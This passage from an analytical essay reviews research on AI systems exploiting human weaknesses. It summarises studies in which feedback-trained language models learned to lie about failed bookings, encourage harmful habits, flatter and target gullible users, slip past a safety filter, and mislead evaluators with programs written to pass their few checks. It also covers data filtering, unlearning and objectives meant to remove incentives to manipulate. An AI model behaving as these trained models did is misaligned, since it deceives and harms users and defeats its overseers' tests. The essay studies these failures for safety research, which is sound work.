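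Dezfouli and colleagues report that the method also worked in a task that required people to hold back a response and in a two-player exchange game. In the game, one version of the adversary aimed for an unfair result and another for a fair one.

The adversary knew people's policies, but nobody gave it an account of what they wanted or a list of their biases. The experiment supports the claim that an AI can turn such knowledge into influence, at least when it controls all the feedback a person receives. It doesn't show that the influence was harmful. People had no reason beforehand to prefer either square, and it isn't foolish to return to the one that seems to give more reward.

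In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied what such adversaries change in the people they steer. They replaced the large network with very small ones, whose workings they could inspect, and propose using the small networks to check whether a system's rewards are covertly steering its users. *Attractor Inversion* reports that, in the game with two squares, the adversary significantly shifted only the states that the simulated player settles into when choices go unrewarded. So a model of policy can also reveal which part of a person's decision process an adversary is using. Calling that part an irrationality would still require a normative assumption.

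Practising on a model before approaching people has since become easier. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it on language models in place of volunteers. It is meant for researchers who want to try out a study, and the 12 social scientists who tested it stressed that simulated results can't replace evidence from people. Anyone who used it to rehearse manipulation would face the same limitation. Dezfouli's adversary got the network it had practised on to choose the target 76% of the time, but its success rate was about 6 percentage points lower with real people.

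### Assistants that manipulate

Many AI systems can talk to people, though most don't control every reward a person receives. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with either a neutral or a manipulative AI assistant. Those with a manipulative assistant were significantly more likely to shift their preferences towards harmful options and away from the best ones.

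For emotional decisions, the researchers were interested in vulnerabilities such as low self-esteem and sensitivity to peer pressure. Knowledge of these is closer to knowledge of irrationalities than anything in Dezfouli's game. But an assistant built on a language model also has general knowledge of what people want and how they tend to react, and it learns more from what the person tells it. The trial can't show which kind of knowledge caused the harm, because it mainly compared assistants with different aims.

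The decisions were also hypothetical, to protect the participants. Somebody who rates a bad investment highly in an experiment might be more careful with her own savings. But a company's assistant could talk to her every day for a year, which would give it far more opportunities to influence her.

### What knowledge of the individual adds

An AI can influence a population without knowing anything about its individual members. Companies that automatically enrolled new employees in a savings plan, for example, didn't need to know who would have signed up anyway. Knowing about individuals helps an AI only if it can treat them differently and they differ in how they respond.

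Suppose a company wants 1,000 people to switch electricity supplier. A message about cost would persuade 100 of them, and a message about the environment would persuade 80. If these are 180 different people, a system that knows who responds to which message can persuade all 180, while a system without that knowledge would send everyone the message about cost and persuade 100. If the 80 are all among the 100, knowing who responds to which message adds nothing. The value of knowing individuals therefore depends on how much people differ in what persuades them, which may vary by topic.

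Experiments on persuasion have had mixed results. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that personal information helped a language model persuade people in debates. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025, *Science*) found that personalisation added little compared with other factors. Both results could hold if personal details help in some arguments but other factors, such as how developers trained the model, usually matter more.

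Personal details such as age or occupation are only evidence about a person's preferences, policy and irrationalities, and they seem to be weak evidence. When Pilli and Nallur removed such details from the input, GPT-4.1 predicted which biases would appear about as well as before. A person's recent behaviour in the same situation is more informative. Both Centaur and Dezfouli's adversary relied on records of such behaviour and had no biographical information. By this standard, Ana's last ten evenings are more useful to her app than her date of birth.

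### Comparing the three kinds of knowledge

None of these experiments compared three systems, one given only people's preferences, one only their policy and one only their irrationalities. Two come close to comparing the effects of giving a system people's policy with those of giving it their irrationalities.

Before testing people, Dezfouli and colleagues tried their method on 1,000 simulated players that followed the same known learning rule. Researchers in a previous study had worked out how to steer such players using full knowledge of the rule, which amounts to knowing the planner. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had only a network that predicted the players' choices, but it got them to choose the target 73% of the time, a similar result to the previous study's. Knowing exactly how the players learned apparently gave little advantage over being able to predict their choices. This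 fits the earlier argument that an AI whose only goal is influence can do at least as well with π as with p.

Pilli and Nallur made the other comparison by giving GPT-4.1 different instructions. A neutral version told it only that it was taking part in a study, while another told it to act like a human and be highly susceptible to biases such as framing and status quo bias. The second version gave the model the names of some human irrationalities but not their strength. The model then showed a bias in 11 of the 12 cases, including 5 of the 6 in which people had shown none. It matched people in 7 cases, compared with 9 under the neutral instructions. It followed more closely how a demanding conversation changed each bias, with a correlation of 0.77 instead of 0.60, but with only six problems this difference could easily be chance.

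Neither comparison involves preferences, so the part of Gorman and Armstrong's ranking with the best theoretical support, that an AI is safer knowing people's preferences (R) than their irrationalities (p), has not been tested directly on people. A trial could test it by giving several assistants the same goal and the same model but different information about each participant. One would receive what she said she wanted, another a record of her choices, and a third a description of her weaknesses. The researchers would have to measure how often each assistant achieved its goal and how much this harmed the participants, judged by standards the participants had set before the conversation began.

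## Do systems learn to exploit human weaknesses without being told of them?

Suppose Ana's app starts with no information about her. Each evening it either starts the next episode or leaves the screen still, and it scores a point if she keeps watching. After ten evenings of each, it has nine points from automatic starts and two from still screens, so from then on it starts every episode. The app now exploits her weakness every night, but it has stored only two success rates, 90% and 20%, neither of them labelled as a weakness.

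Engagement optimisation means choosing whatever raises clicks, watch time or other activity. A system that does this learns people's policy one reaction at a time, including the effects of their irrationalities. The app would have learned to offer Ana a series she loves in the same way, since that also earns points. Whether such a system harms people therefore depends on how often exploiting a weakness is the easier way to earn them.

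### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can harm its users by reading their behaviour as preference, even if its owners only want to make them happy. They give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that somebody will take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would do no harm, because she is unlikely to have eaten salad against her own wishes.

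Their model splits each user into two decision-makers, one impulsive and one that thinks ahead. Call g the probability that a video appeals to the impulsive side. If it does, she goes straight on to the next video. If it doesn't, the thoughtful side decides, and leaves once she has had enough. Any video she watches after that point is worth nothing to her and still costs her time. On average she watches this many extra videos:

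g + g² + g³ + … = g / (1 − g)

In an example with our own numbers, a video she still wants is worth 1.5 to her, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. She therefore gains 0.5 from each video she wants and loses 1 on each one she no longer wants.

| | Videos she wants | g | Extra videos | Length of visit | Value of visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 5 | 50% | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
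| With videos that hold her interest longer | 6 | 50% | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| With videos that are harder to stop | 5 | 67% | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |

Both changes lengthen her visits from six videos to seven. A company that judges them by visit length will find them equally good, although one helps her and the other takes away most of what she gained.

The thoughtful side also decides whether to open the app. If the company keeps raising g, her visits lengthen to 7.5 videos at a g of about 71%, where a visit is worth nothing to her. Above that, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this matches a familiar pattern, in which people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. A fall in engagement may therefore come too late to serve as a warning.

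In the model, a person's real preferences are those of their thoughtful side, which is a normative assumption. Given that assumption, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could use even small amounts of data other than engagement records to learn which of their content people consume impulsively, like chips, against those preferences.

### A field experiment with film fans

In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (2018), Zhao, Harper and colleagues compared six recommenders on MovieLens, a website where people rate films and look for new ones. They randomly assigned 1,508 users to the recommenders and followed each user for a month. One recommender predicted the star rating a user would give each film. Another predicted whether the user would do something positive, such as clicking for details, saving the film to a wish list or giving it at least four stars out of five.

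| | Predicts ratings | Predicts actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of further pages of films per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

The recommender that predicted actions doubled the rate of positive actions, but it multiplied the rate of negative ones (ratings of 3.5 stars or less and clicks on "not interested") by 2.6. It also got people to browse far more pages, and across the experiment those who browsed more tended to be less satisfied. The difference in satisfaction between the two recommenders was not statistically significant, but with only about 60 answers per recommender, the survey could have detected only a large difference.

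The experiment shows that a recommender can greatly increase activity without any clear gain in satisfaction, but we don't think it shows a recommender exploiting anybody. A rating of 3.5 stars is a mild complaint, and Zhao and colleagues explain the result by saying that actions are noisier evidence of taste than ratings.

Two of the other recommenders tested possible remedies. One combined predicted ratings with predicted actions and kept the additional front-page views without significantly increasing browsing of further pages. The other learned from whether a user came back within a week, which may be a better sign that a visit was worthwhile. It did not bring people back more often, and its satisfaction score of 2.62 was the lowest of the six, though the difference was not significant. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their simple linear model was too weak for the task.

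### Learning which users to flatter

A language model can vary its answer for every user, so it has many more ways than a film recommender to win approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company trains a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to follow and the lowest-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations, and they repeated the process.

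| Conversation | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful habit, as in therapy | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip or a table, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure about trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
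| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, all users rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made most therapy users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% were "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

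To see why, suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 7 and encouragement 2, while gameable users rate sound advice 3 and encouragement 9.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 3 = 6.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04 |

Targeting gives the highest average, but only by 0.12. The training method can magnify this advantage because it learns from the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. If it ranks all conversations together and gameable users give the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could supply almost a third of the examples the system learns to imitate.

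It is debatable whether anyone had told this model about human weaknesses. Before each conversation it received a profile of the user, written as an assistant's memory. One profile described a smoker who tends to follow suggestions without questioning them. Williams and colleagues report that the targeting also emerged when the profiles did not say that gameable users were gullible, so the model could identify them by other cues. But Llama had learned about people from a huge amount of text before the experiment. Unlike Ana's app, it started with information about p. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use such information against people without being instructed to.

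The result also suggests a risk in assistants that remember their users, because each stored detail is a possible cue. Williams and colleagues did not vary how much the model remembered, so they can't say how far memory increases the effect. They suggest that a user's own feedback could, even by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with her profile.

When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, often writing that it would manipulate or deceive the user for their own benefit. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. Still, anyone checking it for a plan to exploit a weakness would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user.

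### Remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this behaviour. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. It made little difference in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A user would soon have discovered the lie at the airport but may never discover why the assistant mentioned the weather. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but the model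 learned to give them from the borderline cases that passed.

Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The researchers ran published tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. Scores often stayed the same after training even when all users were gameable, and they did not change when only 2% were. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, so a company relying on these tests could have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

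All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some conditions were artificial, such as a booking tool that failed every time. The study therefore shows that the behaviour can emerge, but not how common it is among real assistants. Its relevance depends on whether a small share of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems very likely to us.

Companies have met a milder form of the problem in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll are sceptical of the best-known experiment on the subject, but they write in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that training on user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

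### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of RLHF training on real people. When a company trains a language model by RLHF, a reward model stands in for human raters. If raters overlook certain errors, the reward model usually will too, and the language model can earn a high score by making errors of that kind.

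The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write computer programs. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer and 10 programming students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the work came from before or after the training.

| Task and training signal | Change in answers approved (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
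|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, scored by a model of people's general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave correct answers barely more often than before. Evaluators said the invented evidence in the new answers was more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less.

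The programming task shows most clearly how a system can learn to exploit a human limit through its training signal. In a pilot study, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. To imitate this, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They did not tell the model how people check programs, but they based the reward on it. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote and were harder to read. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test an evaluator tried.

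Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that Wen and colleagues' set-up left the model little choice but to do so. The code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have found the correct answer to 86–88% of the questions. The model that scored the answers never saw the passages, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

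Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, which used questions and general preferences. They used a newer model that could fit the whole passage, and they also showed the passage to the scoring model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they again left text out but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result may therefore have depended on the older model as well as on the missing text.

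The critique did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, and nothing in it contradicts Wen and colleagues' finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. But that model had no good way to be right, and neither did the booking assistant whose tool always failed. In both cases, training rewarded dishonest answers when the model had no honest way to earn the reward. Where the model could earn the reward by reading the passage, it did so.

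The therapy conversations don't fit this pattern, because the model was always able to give sound advice, but gameable users rated that advice lower. Improving a model's abilities would remove the incentive to mislead in cases that fit the pattern, but not in cases like the therapy conversations.

Paid raters may also be harder to exploit than users. A model normally has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, as Williams and colleagues note. A user, however, reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation she is about to rate, which could let the model tailor its tricks to her.

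### Harm from wording

A system can also trigger people's biases without being rewarded for it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people who reported medical training answered questions from the US medical licensing examination. They then read an analysis by one of eight language models and could change their answers.

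The analyses raised overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. But in 2.81% of cases on average, a participant changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small Llama model. In 19 of these cases, the analysis had also reached the correct answer. One participant correctly judged that a patient who heard well needed no treatment for earwax, but changed her mind because the analysis mentioned that the earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues read this as a sign of loss aversion.

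These figures can't show how much of the harm came from the wording. The models also differed in the facts they gave, and some people would probably have changed a correct answer on a second look even without an analysis.

To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same facts to present. In this part of the study, DeepSeek-V3.1 simulated the decision-makers, playing both a rational reader and one prompted to show human biases. The two readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 had written the text and on 14.6% when Llama-3.1-8B had. With the Llama text, the biased reader was 74% accurate and the rational one 80%. Two readers with different instructions will inevitably disagree sometimes, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single figure. That comparison suggests that clumsy wording is mainly a problem with small models.

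The study also provides some evidence on whether training on preferences makes wording more harmful. Cheng and colleagues tested four models before and after training on comparisons between answers. The rational reader's advantage shrank in three of them, in one case from 7.7 to 0.8 percentage points, and grew in the fourth from 3.9 to 5.5. If rewarding preferred answers always taught models to exploit biases, we would expect the advantage to grow in all four.

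### Ignorance at the start

Gorman and Armstrong's ordering is based on what a system knows, but for a system that keeps learning from people's reactions, what it is rewarded for matters more than what it knows at the start. In their simulation, the ignorant recommender gradually came to behave like the one that knew both the user's preferences and her irrationalities. The experiments with language models suggest that this result doesn't depend on the formulas they chose. A system that starts without knowing people's irrationalities can still learn to exploit them if its training rewards exploitation.

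Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness instead of on a stand-in for human approval. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled the evaluators far less often. Nobody had removed any of the models' knowledge of people, so the difference came from the reward.

We would therefore expect an app with a complete list of Ana's weaknesses, scored on whether she is asleep by eleven, to be safer than an app with no list that is scored on minutes watched. The ordering still applies to two systems with the same reward. A system that starts with p can exploit people from the first day, while one that has to learn from their reactions needs time and may never find the rarer weaknesses.

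But what a system has learned by trial and error is harder to find and remove than a written list of biases. Its makers can't delete Ana's weakness from two success rates, or from the billions of parameters of a language model that passes the usual tests. They would have to know that she regrets the episodes that start by themselves, which is knowledge of p, to notice that the app is exploiting her. Makers who avoided the subject would see only that she was watching more.

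## Can the dangerous knowledge be withheld, or only its use limited?

Ana's app learned from two success rates how to exploit her, so withholding every psychology textbook from it would not have protected her. To prevent such a system from learning this, its makers would also have to withhold her reactions. The alternative is to let an AI learn about people but restrict how it uses that knowledge.

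### AI that doesn't model people

The most thorough way to withhold the knowledge is to build AI that learns as little as possible about people. Kumar and Garrabrant argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean anything an AI learns about what people value, what they approve of or how they think. They didn't consider their argument decisive, but they wanted more research on practical systems that could work without such models.

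They worry mainly that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI has a model of humans. Suppose an AI designs a public transport system for a new city, and engineers inspect the plan before anyone builds it. If the AI has learned about transport but not about engineers, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it has also learned what engineers approve of, it can make the plan look better to them without making it better.

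An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the AI's plans are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI has no human model, 20% of the bad plans also pass by chance, so an approved plan has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 82% chance of being good. If a human model lets the AI get 90% of its bad plans approved, that chance falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 50%, the same as for a plan the engineers haven't inspected.

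Even an AI built without human models may end up fooling its engineers if they keep adjusting it until they like its plans. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure towards deception to be weaker than in an AI that models humans, because it acts only when somebody inspects a plan and not throughout the AI's search for one.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming error could reverse the sign of an AI's objective. An AI built to satisfy human preferences would then try to frustrate them, whereas one built to solve puzzles would just fail at puzzles. A human model would also help a faulty system hide what it was doing or manipulate its operators. Even if the system worked correctly, someone could extort an AI that cares about the things people value by threatening those things. Two further risks are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer,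 and a system that predicts people might come to contain agents with goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant consider the latter only slightly more likely with human models than without.

The risk of a sign error is an argument against teaching an AI people's preferences, which Gorman and Armstrong consider the safest kind of knowledge. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different failures. A recommender that maximises viewing has no reason to frustrate Ana's preferences, whereas a sign error is a danger for an AI whose makers tried to align it and made a mistake.

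An AI without human models could still prove theorems or work out how to manufacture things atom by atom. Its makers could train it in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. Kumar and Garrabrant also list safety research that needs no human model, such as methods for containing an AI, interrupting it safely and limiting its side effects.

They concede that avoiding human models would have serious drawbacks. It isn't obvious how a machine that proves theorems would bring about a future that people want. A transport system is for people, so describing the task of designing one reveals something about them, and a set of puzzles reveals something about whoever designed it. Explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about, and imitating human thought may be the best way to make an AI perform well. Human oversight also makes human models harder to avoid, because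 an AI will learn about people when they correct its reasoning.

### What language models learn from human text

Companies have since built their most capable systems by training them to predict text that people wrote. A model can't predict the next line of a married couple's argument without learning something about what people want and how they misjudge each other.

The philosopher Carlsmith sees an advantage in this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems will develop strange, inhuman motives that become catastrophic once the systems are powerful. Carlsmith replies that a language model has to learn early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty", and that later training can build on these concepts. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make humans aim directly at spreading their genes, because until recently they had no concept of that goal.

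Carlsmith acknowledges that a model may understand honesty without caring about it. He claims only that understanding a concept early makes it more likely to shape what the model later aims for. As evidence, he cites how well models have behaved after fairly simple training, including in situations somewhat unlike those they were trained on. He still thinks their motives may turn out to be strange, and that relying on strange motives in a system cleverer than people would be extremely dangerous.

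If Carlsmith is right, removing a model's knowledge of people could make it less safe. To refuse to manipulate people, a model has to recognise manipulation, which requires some idea of what a person would choose if nobody interfered with her judgement, and of how judgement fails. A model without this knowledge might avoid the word "manipulate" and still frighten a customer into buying insurance.

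### Filtering out knowledge of biology

Developers can try to remove a model's knowledge of one subject instead of all its knowledge of people. They can filter the subject out of the training data, or use unlearning, which changes a trained model to suppress what it has learned about the subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed some of these documents to a small classifier and put back those it classified as harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

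O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on either the filtered or the unfiltered data. When a test scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than random guessing on the removed subject. When the models could compare the options, they did somewhat better, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

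Filtering was also hard to undo. Anyone with a copy of a model can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about the forbidden subject. Circuit breaking, one of the best unlearning methods, scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, but its effect soon wore off even when the new training text was harmless and unrelated to biology. According to O'Brien and colleagues, unlearning methods in general are open to attack, often have serious side effects and are hard to evaluate.

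However, a filtered model could still use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. When given a summary of a relevant scientific paper, it answered questions about the paper well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the summary.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology by adding documents rewritten to contain errors. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often improved the filtered models' scores on the forbidden subject. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to help them guess.

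All these models were small, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to do harm. Within those limits, the study shows that developers can keep knowledge of a technical subject out of a model with little downside.

### Why human error is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, and not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Two other teams had removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes less resistant to certain attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. Those teams suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it, which fits Carlsmith's argument.

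A filter could find precise accounts of human error, such as textbooks on cognitive bias, sales manuals and guides to designing apps that people can't put down. It would have far more trouble with everything else people have written about their mistakes, because a novel about a gambler or a forum post by someone who stayed up until 2 a.m. again contains no technical terms. Even a shop's list of prices ending in 99 is evidence of how people judge prices. Removing all such text would leave very little to train on.

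Filtering also fails when the model receives the missing information later, which always happens with a system that deals with people. A would-be terrorist has to find the relevant biology and give it to the model, whereas Ana gives her app evidence of her weakness every evening just by using it.

Restoring the knowledge would also take few resources. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data, since the biology documents they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000. But any company with an app already has records of human choices, and Centaur needed little extra training to learn from such records.

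Filtering textbooks and sales manuals might still make a model slower to invent certain tricks, but it would also remove explanations that a helpful assistant could use to warn people about those tricks.

### Removing the reason to change people

If an AI can't be kept ignorant, its makers can try to give it no reason to use what it knows. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to do this for "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to say what the right state is and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs are one of the paper's examples.

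The method scores each action as if it had no effect on the delicate part:

score of a = U(a, Z(ā))

Here a is the action the AI is considering, and ā is a default action, such as doing nothing. Z(ā) is how the delicate part would have developed after the default action, and U is the total reward. The AI may know exactly how to change someone's beliefs, but it gets no reward for changing them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) has an example that shows the difference. Each day, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the idea at first and rates the first day of conspiracy theories −100. By the next day he has become a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each further day of them +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his old views. Suppose the AI plans five days ahead and a day of doing nothing counts as 0.

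| Whose preferences score each day | Five days of conspiracy theories | Five days of doing nothing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's on that day | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 0 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the end | 5 × 100 = 500 | 0 | Converts him |
| Bob's at the start | 5 × −100 = −500 | 0 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's as they would be if the AI did nothing | 5 × −100 = −500 | 0 | Leaves him alone |

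Farquhar and colleagues' method, in which Bob's preferences are the delicate part, corresponds to the last row. Recommenders that plan ahead to maximise clicks correspond to the top row, because a click shows what someone wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training language models on human ratings to the second row, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

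Whether scoring by Bob's preferences at the start is just as safe depends on when the AI first meets him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will even convert him back if he changes his mind.

Making the AI plan less far ahead would help in this case. Converting Bob benefits the AI only from the third day, so an AI that looked two days ahead would have no reason to do it. But misleading headlines bring clicks immediately and lose the reader's trust later, so an AI that ignores the future would use them, while one that planned further ahead might not.

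Under Farquhar and colleagues' method, an AI can still observe the delicate part. In their illustration, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short one 10. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and gets 10. A robot with the modified objective takes the long path, because it scores the short path as if the person were still there. If the person falls in by accident, however, the robot takes the short path. Its good behaviour therefore doesn't always come from concern for the person, and nothing in the objective makes it stop to help.

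### Testing it on recommenders

Removing an AI's reason to change people doesn't stop it from changing them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow fonder of whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. It could not stop the drift, because even random recommendations change the simulated users' tastes. The approach is safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

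In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead penalised a recommender for changing its users' preferences. They judged the items users chose by three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they had at the start, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalised recommender gave all three equal weight, while the ordinary one used only the first.

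| How much users valued what they chose | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| By their preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that looked only at engagement (the top row) would see a 30% loss. But judged by their initial preferences, users got almost nothing from the ordinary recommender, which had moved them towards tastes that made their choices more predictable.

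In these results, the recommender trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would first have to predict how people's preferences might change, so the researchers also trained a neural network to predict these changes from 7,500 records of past choices. Recommenders trained against the network produced similar results. The network overestimated the ordinary recommender's total across the three measures (7.17, when the true total was 3.36), but it correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher (15.15, when the true total was 15.52).

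The users were simulated, and the researchers had designed them so that manipulation would be rewarded. Random recommendations are also only a rough substitute for having no recommender. But the experiment shows that to limit use by penalising a recommender for changing people, its makers need a model of how people change, which is the kind of knowledge they might have preferred to withhold from it.

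These objectives also discourage good influence. A language course is useless if its students' abilities and interests stay the same, and people go to therapy to change. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. One of their proposals allows an AI to influence someone only if every version of that person who might result would prefer the influence to the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule only allows the AI to do nothing. They note that people help each other without an exact theory of whose preferences should count, and hope that AI systems could make similarly acceptable compromises.

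### Exploiting a weakness without changing it

None of these objectives would protect Ana as they stand, because her app uses a weakness she already has. It doesn't change what she wants, and she is as susceptible to automatic starts in December as she was in January.

In principle, Farquhar and colleagues' method could cover this too. The makers could treat Ana's ability to switch off as the delicate part and a still screen as the default. The modified score would then give an automatic start only the 20% that a still screen earns, instead of 90%, so the app would not raise its score by starting automatically. It could still raise its score by offering her a series she liked better.

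This works only if the makers know why automatic starts keep Ana watching. The woman who loves late television and can't be bothered to press buttons behaves the same way, but for her an automatic start is a convenience, which the modified score would take away. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to draw the map of causes and decide which parts are delicate, that psychological states are hard to observe, and that experiments alone generally can't measure the effect of an action along just one path. For weaknesses, drawing the map means separating planner from reward, which requires normative assumptions.

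However, the knowledge can stay in the program that calculates the app's score, rather than in the app itself. The makers can inspect and correct it there. The app may learn from its scores that automatic starts are not worth using, but not learn why.

### Putting values in writing

Developers also tell language models in words what to value. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, called a constitution. A model then uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and its choices replace some of the human ratings in further training. OpenAI publishes a similar document for its models, the Model Spec.

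Such a document can give an AI part of R directly, labelled as preferences, as Gorman and Armstrong recommend. It can also supply normative assumptions that behaviour can't, such as that a considered wish should usually count for more than an impulse. Because it is in plain language, people outside the company can read it and object.

Giving a model written values works only because the model has already learned from human text what the words mean. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, for example, forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses. A model cannot follow that rule unless it knows what a psychological weakness is, and filtering would remove that knowledge.

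Written values are also general. A company can't list Ana's bedtime in its constitution, so the model still has to learn about her from what she says and does. Writing a value down also doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it. If later training rewards flattery, a model may learn to flatter regardless of what its constitution says, as models did when they learned from users who could be gamed.

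### Laws and company rules

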